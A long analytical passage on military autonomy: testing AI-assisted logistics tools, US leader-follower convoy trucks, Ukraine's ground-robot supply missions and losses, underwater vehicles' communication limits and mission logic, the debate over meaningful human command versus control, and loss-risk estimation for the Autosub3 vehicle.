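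Transcom could not have waited for a conventional test. One release of the older air-operations software needed extra testing from October 2023 to January 2024, which was longer than the whole air war against Iran. Delay is also risky, because an overworked adviser with hundreds of pages of cables to read will also miss things. It was therefore reasonable to start using the tools quickly, but some independent checking could have fitted into the same two weeks.

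For the first few days, the old team could have kept compiling Reed's summary by hand for comparison. After that, someone who had not built the tool could have traced 20 randomly chosen figures back to their sources each morning. If 5 per cent of the figures were wrong, 20 checks would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and 60 checks over three mornings would have a 95 per cent chance. To check the cable tool, someone needs to read a random selection of the cables it left out. Neither check would reveal that a depot's own count was out of date, so someone still has to ask the depot about critical fuel and ammunition.

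The case for skipping a full test had weakened by eight months into the war, because some of the prototypes were still in use and there had been time to test them properly. Stanley wants to speed up the approvals that software needs before it can run on Pentagon networks, which he calls a bottleneck. Faster approval would get new tools to users sooner, but approval to run on a network does not show that a tool's summaries are correct.

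Tests also go out of date when a tool's underlying software changes. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language features, but that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026 after a contract dispute. The designation requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic has challenged it in court. If Transcom's cable tool relied on Claude, a replacement model might pick out different cables from the same set, and the earlier tests would no longer show how many the tool misses.

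## Driverless supply vehicles in US trials and in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the last few kilometres of a supply route are among the deadliest. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, describes loads passing from large trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Each transfer makes the loads smaller, so the same supplies need more trips, and regular trips show Russian reconnaissance where to look. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. The danger also now starts further back. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) describes Russian drones striking targets in the near rear of the front.

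A driverless vehicle on such a route must keep to its path over broken ground and get round craters, wrecks and people. It must also cope with jamming, which can block satellite navigation, the operator's video or both. If it loses contact, it must stop, turn back or go on. Stopping is usually safe on a training road, but a stationary vehicle is an easy target for a drone. The best choice depends on the load. A vehicle taking water forward can turn back, but one bringing a wounded soldier out should keep going. If one carrying ammunition keeps going, it might reach a position that the enemy has captured since it left.

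### The US Army's leader-follower trucks

Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan led the US Army to look for ways to run convoys with fewer people. Its Expedient Leader Follower project, set up in 2017, needed a crew only in the first truck. Army Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) explains that the lead truck leaves a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs", and each follower's computer works the steering, brakes and throttle to drive along it. According to a 2015 briefing hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association, the Army wanted followers to stay within nine inches of the leader's path and keep a set gap of 10 to 150 metres at up to 55 miles per hour. They also had to avoid obstacles, work without GPS and let a person take over.

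The 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, tested the system on 60 cargo trucks. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes two soldiers in a lead truck with four uncrewed trucks following, and gives nine followers as a goal for the 2030s. Army Times reported that nine was already typical. The figure of four is probably more reliable because Johnson commanded the company.

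Soldiers went out with the trucks for three to five days each month and told the developers what to change. For example, they asked for grid lines on the remote-driving cameras and got them 90 days later. The trucks could not stop at a stop sign or turn left by themselves, since they only copied the lead truck. A human driver could take over if a broken-down vehicle blocked the way or the convoy was ambushed. Johnson and colleagues, who were running or developing the project, made the strong claim that a five-truck convoy could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if every truck had a full crew.

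The US Army published how far its trucks drove, but apparently never how often soldiers had to step in. By October 2021 the trucks at Fort Polk had driven at least 2,000 "unmanned" miles with soldiers riding along. *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* (Tadjdeh, 2022) reports more than 3,000 miles of testing at an exercise in Arizona.

Even if nobody had taken over once in 2,000 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one takeover in about 670 miles, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Four followers on a 100-mile trip cover 400 truck-miles between them, so at that rate the convoy would have a 45 per cent chance of needing at least one takeover, possibly in a truck with no driver aboard.

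RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology May Improve Safety for U.S. Army Convoys* (2020) considered a more cautious "bridging" concept, in which one soldier sits in each follower truck and watches the road and the automation. If five trucks normally carry two soldiers each, the Army's design reduces the number on the road from ten to two, and RAND's reduces it to six. RAND estimated a smaller saving, 28 per cent fewer soldiers at risk, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army could save lives with machine autonomy and unmanned ground vehicle* (2020). The Army's design might also save less than it appears to, because Johnson and colleagues expected some of the freed soldiers to crew vehicles protecting the convoy.

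In 2021 the Army planned to equip six truck companies. An executive at Robotic Research, which made the autonomy software, told Tadjdeh that the basic software did not have "a lot left to do" before deployment, although the Army still had safety tests ahead and wanted more reliable, tougher equipment. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reported that the Army then dropped the project and paid to turn the trucks back into ordinary ones. The Army publicly explained the closure as a decision to buy commercial kits instead of developing its own, so the closure is weak evidence that the trucks had failed. But the Army has not released evidence that they had succeeded either.

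The replacement is supposed to drive in convoys, travel between set points and allow remote driving. According to OEM Off-Highway's *The Rise of Autonomous Convoy Vehicles*, a trade article written by a supplier, the Army kept two companies in the competition in 2025 and planned to choose one by fiscal 2026. One was Forterra, formerly Robotic Research.

### Two hundred thousand missions in Ukraine

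Ukraine put its supply vehicles into service first and is now adding autonomy. Its forces completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions with ground robots from January to November 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported about 2,900 missions for November 2025.

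About 19 of every 20 robot missions in the 3rd Assault Brigade are for supply or evacuation. Bidochko reports that the robots' monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 a year later, and that, according to the brigade, robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield. National Guard units have used robots to evacuate 499 soldiers and deliver almost 6,200 tonnes, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026).

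The mission count is probably fairly reliable. Units log each mission in Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, and specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify it. Units earn points for verified missions and can exchange them for equipment, which gives them a reason to report every success and makes the checking necessary. However, the count includes only completed missions, so it excludes robots that set out and failed.

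Other official numbers warrant more caution. Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but the General Staff's separate tally of Russian robots since 2022 is only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026). "Hit" may include robots that survived, which could explain part of the gap.

A similar problem affects the best-known figure for lives saved. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* says that robots have reduced Ukrainian casualties by up to 30 per cent, citing the General Staff. Bidochko traces the figure to a 2024 General Staff model of how far systematic use of robots *could* reduce casualties in the units they support. Her account is more plausible, because Ukrainian industry delivered only 2,000 ground robots in 2024, compared with 15,000 the following year.

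### How many robots are lost

Russian drones destroy most of the robots, according to the Modern War Institute. Mines, gunfire and rough ground account for other losses, and a broken video link can leave a robot stranded in a crater or on an open road. Links break often, Bidochko explains, because manufacturers designed many early robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes are now 15 to 20 kilometres long. The robots also travel at 15 kilometres an hour or less, so a mission can need hours of uninterrupted control. Operators switch between radio, Starlink satellites, fibre-optic cable and relay drones. Since mid-2026 Russia has also used dedicated jammers against Starlink's frequencies.

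Ukraine does not appear to publish an official loss rate. The head of the manufacturer Tencore said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day, but we can't calculate a loss rate from this without the number of missions. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which summarises an interview with Andrii Kopach, a ground-robot battalion commander in the National Guard's Lava Regiment, reports that robots on active sectors usually last three or four missions. If the risk is the same each time, the chance of losing a robot is 25 to 33 per cent per mission.

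Robots cannot be lasting only three or four missions across the whole front unless production has risen sharply. At that rate, this year's missions would have used up between 50,000 and 70,000 robots, several times the number delivered in 2025. Robots on quieter sectors presumably last much longer.

Bidochko argues that losing a robot is acceptable because it does not cause another casualty. This is true of a robot delivering water, but one sent to evacuate a wounded soldier has a passenger on the way back. If both halves of the trip are equally dangerous, a loss rate of 25 to 33 per cent per mission means that a robot that has picked up a soldier has a 13 to 18 per cent chance of being lost on the return. The soldier may survive the loss of the robot, and the alternative might be a stretcher team crossing the same ground. In one case, Ukraine lost six robots trying to reach a soldier who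 had been trapped for 33 days, and the seventh brought him out. Modern War Institute describes what appears to be the same rescue and adds that he travelled in an armoured capsule, which helped him survive repeated drone strikes and at least one mine blast.

### Remote driving and the Lava Regiment's test

Operators drive most of these robots remotely. Bidochko finds that most systems sold as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The head of Ark Robotics, a manufacturer, estimates that at most 1 per cent of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. A manufacturer has little reason to understate that share, though the figure is an estimate rather than a count.

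Each extra machine therefore generally needs another operator. It also needs mechanics, and Modern War Institute describes workshops of ten to twelve people inside brigades' uncrewed-systems battalions. People sometimes also have to go to the robot, and a photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows soldiers helping one that had driven onto sand beside the road from Kramatorsk to Druzhkivka.

Driving a vehicle remotely by video is hard even with a good connection. The retired Marine who wrote *Networked for War* once spent nearly forty minutes moving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan, stopping every few metres to compare four camera views because none showed the ground under its tracks. A vehicle that steers itself would remove some of this work and keep moving when the video fails.

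The best-documented test of such a system took place in the Kharkiv sector in October 2026. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the Lava Regiment ran a supply mission in which AI drove 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. A separate system had first travelled the route and built a three-dimensional map of it with lidar (laser ranging). During the mission, the robot's cameras detected the road and obstacles, and its software chose how to steer around the obstacles. The operator could change the route or speed, and took over where vegetation was dense. Kopach describes the operator's new role as dispatcher instead of driver.

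The 93 per cent comes from one trip on a road that the unit had already mapped. InternetUA reports that AI can on average manage only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes because of terrain and barriers. If this refers to distance, an operator would still drive 14 to 16 kilometres of a 20-kilometre route.

The difference largely determines whether one person can supervise several robots. Suppose each robot needs its operator at random moments, and the share of time equals the share of distance.

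| Share of the route driven by AI | Two robots: chance both need the operator at once | Five robots: chance at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (the Lava test) | 0.5% | 4% |
| 25% (typical routes) | 56% | 98% |

One operator could plausibly look after five robots at the test's figure, but at the typical figure even two are too many, because one would often have to wait in the open. The first row also understates the difficulty on bad days, since a jammer may cut off all five robots at once.

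Manufacturers report longer journeys. Tencore says its AI drove the Achilles brigade's robots on a 17-hour route and calls this the world's first such operation (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). In an interview published three weeks earlier, the company had called its own summer mission "maybe" the first. How often an operator took the controls matters more than whether the operation was the first.

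### What would carry over to a convoy with no driver

The American and Ukrainian vehicles leave different jobs to people.

| | US leader-follower trials | Most Ukrainian robots | Lava test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the commander's intent | The crew of the lead truck | The operator and the operator's commander | The operator and the operator's commander |
| What the machine decides alone | Steering, speed and gap behind the leader | Little beyond a preset path or a simple obstacle | How to steer along a mapped route |
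| Where the people are | At the front of the convoy | Away from the vehicle | Away from the vehicle |
| People needed to drive | Two for five trucks | About one per robot | One for one robot, with several as the aim |

The American design needs fewer people per vehicle, but they ride in the lead truck, which is the most likely to reach a mine first. Ukraine uses roughly one operator per robot so that nobody has to be on the road.

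A fully autonomous convoy would have no crew in the lead truck and no remote drivers. The American trials offer limited evidence about such a convoy, because a crew in the lead truck chose the path and the other trucks followed it. Reliable following would still help the trucks behind if the lead truck could find a safe path by itself, but the Army's results cannot show whether it could.

More of the Ukrainian experience would carry over, mainly what it shows about vehicle damage and losses. Drones and mines will damage a truck however it is steered, so a convoy planner should expect heavy losses on similar ground and will need workshops near the front. Losses from broken communication links should fall if the vehicle can drive itself. Losses to drones could rise or fall. A remote operator who no longer has to steer can watch for drones, as the Lava Regiment intends, but nobody can do so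 for a vehicle that is out of contact.

The 203,019 missions provide very little evidence about autonomous driving, since people drove most of them. The Lava test is more relevant, and takeovers are the right measure. The next tests should count them over many trips, on roads not scanned beforehand and with the link switched off.

None of these trials tested whether a vehicle could act on the purpose of a delivery, as the lieutenant in the invented supply-order example does when a gun battery moves. A remote operator can do this for the vehicle, but only while the communications link works.

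## Underwater vehicles that work out of contact

An uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is out of contact for most of an ordinary mission, whereas a supply robot in Ukraine loses its link when something goes wrong. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A GPS signal loses most of its strength within a few centimetres of the surface, so a submerged vehicle has to work out its position from its speed and heading. Navies reach submerged submarines with very-low-frequency radio, but it penetrates only some tens of metres and carries little data. It also needs an enormous transmitter on shore, so a submarine cannot reply the same way.

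Light carries much more data than sound, but only over short distances. In *Team Players*, Strachan imagines a vehicle racing to an optical receiver on a seabed cable so that a watch officer can see its pictures and order an attack. That could work around a harbour or pipeline that the defender has wired in advance, but is unlikely to work off an enemy's coast. A vehicle can also surface to get a GPS fix and use a satellite link, but this takes time, risks being seen, and is impossible under ice. Most missions therefore have to rely on sound, which travels for kilometres but is slow, and an enemy can hear it.

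### What an operator can learn from 15 kilometres away

Suppose a vehicle is searching for mines at 1.5 metres per second, 15 kilometres from its mother ship. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an acoustic message takes about ten seconds to arrive. Suppose also that the acoustic modem sends 200 bits per second, though the real rate depends on the equipment, the depth and the noise in the water.

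| Message | Size | Time until all of it arrives | Distance the vehicle covers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop and return | 20 bytes | 11 seconds | 16 m |
| Position, depth, battery and fault code | 50 bytes | 12 seconds | 18 m |
| Small picture of one sonar contact | 20 kilobytes | 13.5 minutes | 1.2 km |
| Detailed sonar image | 1 megabyte | 11 hours | 60 km |

The operator can learn where the vehicle is and that its software has found something like a mine, but cannot look at a detailed image until the search is over. If the operator takes 30 seconds to think, a status report and the order that answers it take about 53 seconds in total, and the vehicle moves 79 metres in that time. That is fast enough to call off a survey or choose between plans already on board, but too slow to steer round a net.

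Each transmission from the vehicle may also reveal its position, so a commander who wants it to stay hidden can have it receive orders without replying. The mother ship can then still send orders, including a recall, but its crew cannot confirm that they arrived.

The vehicle's estimate of its position can also drift. If it drifts by 0.3 per cent of the distance travelled, it will be 90 metres out after 30 kilometres. That error may not matter for a general map of the seabed, but it could lead the vehicle to record a mine as outside a 200-metre shipping channel when it is inside.

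### Waypoints and abort rules

There are several ways to put a commander's intent on board before launch, and an invented minehunting order shows how they differ:

> The **purpose** is to get a relief ship safely into the port at 0600. The **method** is to survey the western channel with sonar from 2200. The **end state** is a channel 200 metres wide with every mine-like object in it listed, and the list back aboard by 0400. The **limits** are that the vehicle stays inside the marked area, keeps 20 metres from any suspicious object and sends no signals except in an emergency.

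Shortly after midnight the vehicle meets something nobody planned for, a boat at anchor with a net hanging across the survey lane.

The simplest mission file is a list of waypoints with a speed and depth for each leg, plus rules for when to abort. Scientists used this method to send the British research vehicle Autosub3 under an Antarctic glacier in 2009. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes a run in which the vehicle was to turn back to open water at a waypoint about 50 kilometres under the ice, or earlier if the gap between seabed and ice became too narrow.

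In the minehunting mission, the rule might be to abort after two failed attempts to pass an obstacle. The vehicle would then be back by 0100 with less than half the survey done, but the crew would know exactly which part was missing and have time to send the vehicle out again. People can also read the whole plan before launch and predict what the vehicle will do.

It is difficult to choose an abort action that is safe everywhere on the route. Floating to the surface makes sense in the open sea, but under a glacier it would trap the vehicle against the ice, and in an enemy harbour it might lead to the vehicle's capture.

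### Behaviours weighed against each other

A more flexible method gives the vehicle several behaviours that run at once, such as following a lane, avoiding collisions and staying in an area. *Morpheus* (2022) describes a small underwater vehicle that runs software of this kind, called MOOS-IvP. Users still supply waypoints, a search area and a speed. They also define modes, which determine when each behaviour is active.

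Each behaviour gives a score to every possible action. A technique called interval programming then picks the heading *h*, speed *s* and depth *d* that make the weighted sum of the scores as large as possible:

*w*₁*f*₁(*h*, *s*, *d*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*h*, *s*, *d*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*h*, *s*, *d*)

Here *f*₁ is the first behaviour's scoring function, *w*₁ is its weight, and *n* is the number of active behaviours. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), the possible actions form a grid of separate values, and each scoring function consists of linear pieces. A function can have several peaks, which is useful near an obstacle because passing on the left and passing on the right may both be good while the course halfway between them leads to a collision.

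The table uses invented scores to illustrate the choice at the net. The first two behaviours both have a weight of 1, and the last two columns show the totals for different weights on avoiding the net.

| Heading | Follow the lane | Stay in the area | Avoid the net | Total, avoidance weight 2 | Total, avoidance weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | **200** |
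| 40° left | 60 | 20 | 90 | 260 | 125 |
| 40° right | 60 | 100 | 70 | **300** | 195 |

When the collision-avoidance behaviour has a weight of 2, the vehicle turns right and passes the net. At a weight of 0.5, the vehicle goes straight into the net, because going straight scores 200 points and turning right scores 195. This happens even though the collision-avoidance behaviour is running and scoring correctly. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any limit. If the commander intends a limit to be absolute, the software should remove the forbidden actions before it adds up any scores.

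Researchers already treat collision avoidance and staying in bounds differently from other behaviours. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes a competition whose organisers required every entry to run both at all times. In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026), vehicles rescuing swimmers can choose any heading and a speed of up to three metres per second. An evolutionary algorithm developed the rescue behaviour, but people wrote the rules for avoiding collisions and staying in bounds. The same split is sensible for military vehicles, provided that the evolved behaviours cannot outweigh the fixed rules when the two are added together.

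If the weights are right, the vehicle goes round the net, rejoins its lane and returns at 0330 with a list of contacts. The survey has a 60-metre gap where the net was, which the list does not show. The crew could take the gap for clear water, but a lack of contacts there does not show that it is clear, just as an empty radar screen at Port Shuaiba could not show that the sky was clear. Every behaviour worked as designed, but none of them represented the relief ship's need for a fully searched channel.

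### Goal reasoning

Goal reasoning, which researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have worked on since about 2010, tries to represent that need. The vehicle carries a model of what should happen and a set of goals it may adopt. At the net, the software would go through these steps:

1. **Compare events with expectations.** By now the sonar should have covered the first two-fifths of the channel without a break. There is a 60-metre gap and an object at the surface.
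2. **Explain the mismatch.** The best match in the software's model is a fishing boat at anchor, which will probably stay until morning.
3. **Pick a new goal.** The ship needs a safe channel, and the channel can bend. There is room inside the marked area to survey a strip east of the net.
4. **Check the limits and the time.** The extra strip takes 20 minutes, so the vehicle can still be back by 0400.

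This is close to what the lieutenant in the supply-order example would do when a gun battery moves. But it depends heavily on the second step. A boat that sits over a shipping channel at midnight may be laying mines. If it is, the lanes the vehicle has already searched may no longer be safe, and the vehicle should break its silence to report. Software whose model contains only fishing boats and wrecks will choose one of them and plan competently for the wrong situation. A naval officer might make the same mistake, but could also become suspicious without a list of things to suspect.

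| Method | What people write before launch | What the ship has by 0400 |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints and abort rules | A route and reasons to give up | Part of a survey, with time for a second attempt |
| Weighted behaviours | Scoring functions, weights and modes | A nearly complete survey, with a gap that may go unnoticed |
| Goal reasoning | Expectations, explanations and permitted goals | A complete channel if the explanation was right |

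Testing gets harder from the top row to the bottom. An officer can check a route by reading it, but checking weighted behaviours takes simulations with obstacles in many positions. Checking goal reasoning means asking which explanations are missing. As a compromise, the commander can approve a short menu of goals before launch, such as bending the channel, returning to the gap later or coming home. If the order allows a signal, the vehicle can then report the mismatch in 12 seconds and the operator can pick from the menu in another 11, without needing a picture.

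Commanders do not think in scoring functions, so a person or a program has to translate what they want. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns plain language into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. Strachan describes two university projects, Word2Wave and OceanChat, that convert instructions into structured missions for underwater vehicles. He also warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. For example, "survey the channel" could become a plan with a sonar setting too coarse to find small mines. An aerial drone's operator might notice and correct such an error during the flight. With a UUV, the last good opportunity to catch it is a read-back before launch, like the one Sherman gave Grant.

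*Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments* (Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal, 2023) draws on earlier research suggesting that people can leave more decisions to the machine in simple surroundings and need more control as complexity grows. Its example of a simple setting is well-known home waters, and its example of a complex one is a poorly mapped foreign coast. The paper is conceptual and reports no trials. For underwater vehicles, foreign coasts are also where contact is hardest to keep. If the crew cannot take more control there, the remaining option is to give the vehicle a smaller job.

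### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues would accept that the crew has no control in the usual sense. Under their "meaningful human command", a commander sets the intent and bounds, the machine decides how to act within them, and the commander stays accountable through the ordinary military chain. They object that "meaningful human control" relies on a vulnerable link and also sacrifices speed, because it requires a supervisor who can follow events and intervene. UUVs are about the strongest case for their view, because a commander cannot supervise one closely anyway.

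They also revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission-command principles a machine can meet:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What a UUV crew would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | Test evidence in place of trust |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence | A read-back before launch |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | A purpose the software can check its plan against |
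| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Goals and limits in a form the software can use |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds | A list of permitted goals |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | A risk limit set by a person |

The four changes from "yes and no" to "yes" are based on a fictional story. In it, a driverless ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to notify the commander with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns. The story makes the proposal clear, but it cannot show that a real machine would choose well, because the writers decided the outcome.

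It also has the vehicle relax its limits and take on more authority when contact fails, a rule that would be dangerous in other settings. That may be right for an ambulance, where delay can kill the passenger, but under the same rule an enemy could widen an armed vehicle's authority by jamming it. A UUV is out of contact nearly all the time, so limits that relaxed without contact would rarely apply. The order therefore has to specify which limits are firm and which are flexible. A survey vehicle might be free to return half an hour late, but a vehicle carrying mines should never release them outside the approved area, with or without contact.

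Hepworth and colleagues write that "communication, communication, and communication are necessary for mission command". Much of the communication they want can happen before launch, while the vehicle is still in contact, including a read-back and a discussion of what the vehicle can do. They took the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by Devitt, whose version may suit UUVs better. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", in which people would set down beforehand what the system may do in a range of situations. These are modelled on the instructions patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves.

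Defenders of meaningful human control can answer that it does not require a constant link. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 2018 that control is meaningful when a system responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to a person who understands the system and the moral stakes of using it. A vehicle out of contact for a week could satisfy both conditions. For Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised the term, control included limits on where and for how long a weapon operates.

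Hepworth and colleagues partly concede the point. They list four common elements of meaningful control: trained operators with good information, a way to intervene in time, predictable and well-tested equipment, and clear accountability. Only intervention needs a live link, and they accept that control doesn't have to mean remote driving. Their criticism is effective against the version of meaningful control that requires constant supervision, but much less effective against this broader one.

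Supporters of command and supporters of control could write almost the same order for the minehunting survey. They would disagree more over a vehicle that is allowed to attack. A broad reading of command would let it choose targets that serve the commander's purpose, while supporters of control would want a narrow area, a short period and a specific type of target, or a human decision. The accountability argument does not settle this in favour of command. Hepworth and colleagues are right that a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment, but the Patriot director in 2003 was part of such a chain and apparently did not know what the order to ready the launchers would do.

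### Ghost Shark, Orca and minehunting in war

Australia's navy will face these questions with an armed vehicle, the Ghost Shark. The American company Anduril developed this extra-large UUV with Australian defence scientists. On 19 October 2026 Defence Industry Minister Pat Conroy announced that three payloads had passed secret trials. According to eNCA's *Australia's new Ghost Shark submarines grow some 'teeth'* (2026), the vehicle can carry up to 12 sea mines, equipment for special forces, or Altius aerial drones that form swarms for reconnaissance and strikes.

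The Ghost Shark programme has moved quickly. In September 2025 the government signed a five-year contract worth A$1.7 billion for delivery, maintenance and further development. The Australian Department of Defence's *Equipping the Royal Australian Navy with next generation autonomous undersea vehicles* (2025) describes the prototypes as on budget and ahead of schedule. Seven weeks later the first production vehicle was ready for acceptance tests at sea. The headline of Breaking Defense's *First Ghost Shark extra large AUV delivered to Australian Navy* (2025) was premature, since the article gives January 2026 as the planned delivery date. According to the ministers' statement in Luck's *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026), by October 2026 vehicles were reaching the navy "at an increasing rate", and some of the new payloads were due to take part in an exercise off San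 Diego.

Those are mostly production and purchase milestones. *Australia's Ghost Shark Reveals Its Underwater Warfare Potential* (Ghost Fleet Journal, 2026) notes that the navy received the first vehicle for testing and acceptance, which come before operational use. The navy also has a new unit with its own control centre for uncrewed craft, which *Australian Navy fields Ghost Shark XL AUV* (Army Recognition) presents as a transition to frontline capability. That transition requires a unit and a control centre, but they are weak evidence of how the vehicles perform. *Australia unveils secretive Ghost Shark underwater drone payloads* (Arthur, 2026) describes officials as "furtive" about how they will use Ghost Shark. Because the trials were secret, outsiders cannot tell how often a payload failed or how far a mine landed from its intended position.

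The second of those figures matters because of the mines. A mine keeps operating unsupervised after the vehicle leaves, so laying it this way delegates a decision twice, first to the vehicle and then to the mine. If the vehicle's position estimate is off by 90 metres, the mine may lie in a lane the commander meant to keep open, and the navy's chart will show the wrong position to whoever later has to clear it.

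Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, is also intended to lay mines, but its development has been much slower. The Navy expected the first of five vehicles in December 2020. In September 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the programme was at least three years late and at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original cost estimate. The office criticised the Navy for not making Boeing show that it was ready to build the vehicles before work began. Boeing delivered a first vehicle, meant for testing, in December 2023. The delays are evidence about manufacturing and contracts more than about whether the vehicle can act sensibly out of contact. A crew can only begin to learn that once it has a vehicle to test.

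Navies have more wartime experience with small UUVs that look for mines. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American teams used torpedo-shaped REMUS vehicles, alongside divers and trained dolphins, to search the approaches to the port of Umm Qasr before a British ship brought in aid. The vehicles steered themselves along planned routes and collected sonar data, which the crew reviewed after each run to decide what was a mine. This arrangement also suits the limits of acoustic communication, since a detailed image that would take 11 hours to send by sound takes moments to copy once the vehicle is on deck. However, nobody learns about a mine until the vehicle returns.

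### Estimating the chance of losing a vehicle

Before sending out one of these vehicles, the owner needs to know how likely it is to come back. The best-documented method for estimating this comes from the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, which operated the Autosub vehicles. The centre lost Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. Four years later, it wanted to send Autosub2's successor under the Pine Island Glacier, where engineers could not reach a vehicle that broke down.

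In the method Brito and Griffiths describe, the owner first sets an acceptable probability of loss, based on the costs of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. The chief scientist lists the missions and distances. The engineers then estimate the probability of loss, and if it is too high, they reduce the risk or drop missions from the plan.

The estimate starts from the 67 faults Autosub3 had recorded in about 2,180 kilometres, or one every 32 kilometres. Mechanical problems caused 30 per cent of them and human error 10 per cent. All had occurred in open water and none had led to the loss of the vehicle, so the engineers asked experts how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice or under an ice shelf. Eight outside experts judged 63 faults, and the centre's staff judged the rest.

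The outside experts disagreed widely, with average answers ranging from 7 to 39 per cent for an ice shelf and from 0.2 to 7 per cent for open water. The centre therefore sorted them into optimists and pessimists for each environment and averaged each group separately. This was better than a single average, which would have hidden the disagreement from the person who had to decide.

A survival curve then turns the judgements into a risk for a given distance. It uses a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive:

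*S*(*r*) = the product of (1 − *P*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all faults that occurred before distance *r*

*P*ᵢ is the experts' probability that fault *i* would cause a loss, and *n*ᵢ is the number of past missions that got at least as far as the distance where the fault happened. Suppose one fault happened at 10 kilometres, a distance 40 missions reached, and the experts gave it an 80 per cent chance of causing a loss. This fault multiplies the estimated chance of survival by 1 − 0.8/40, or 0.98. A second fault at 60 kilometres, a distance ten missions reached, has a 30 per cent chance of causing a loss and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 0.3/10, or 0.97. The estimated chance of getting past 60 kilometres is therefore 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95 per cent.

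The first estimates for the glacier were far above what the centre's director had said he would accept. In the table, fast ice is sea ice attached to the coast or glacier, and each range runs from the optimists' estimate to the pessimists'.

| Planned set of missions | Acceptable risk of loss | First estimate | Monitoring distance that made it acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no fast ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
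| Minimum, with fast ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Full, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Full, with fast ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The last column reflects the fact that many faults show up early. On the optimists' figures, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres and by only two in the next 70. If the crew watches the vehicle for the first 30 kilometres, where they can still recover it, and sends it under the ice only if nothing has failed, its chance of surviving the next 70 kilometres is about 98 per cent.

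The engineers also redesigned a faulty actuator and removed that mission's faults from the calculation. This is the least convincing step, because a repair can introduce a new fault. For example, Autosub3's records show that a new type of rudder actuator overheated on its first mission and left the vehicle circling for most of it. The calculation also assumed ten short, fault-free missions that had not yet taken place.

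### The collision under Pine Island Glacier

In January 2009 Autosub3 completed three 60-kilometre missions under the ice. On the fourth, its collision avoidance failed 55 kilometres in and it hit the ice. The vehicle then followed its emergency plan and reached the meeting point in open water with a damaged nose. It had also detected a seabed ridge about 300 metres high, and the scientists wanted two more missions to study it.

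Three of the centre's own experts estimated a 58 per cent chance that such a collision would cause a loss. The team added this estimate to the model and then fitted a smooth curve, *S*(*x*) = exp[−(*x*/3055)^0.5716], with *x* in kilometres. Brito and Griffiths report a risk of loss of about 5 per cent for each new mission and 9 per cent for the two together, based on 100 kilometres under ice and a monitoring distance of 48 kilometres.

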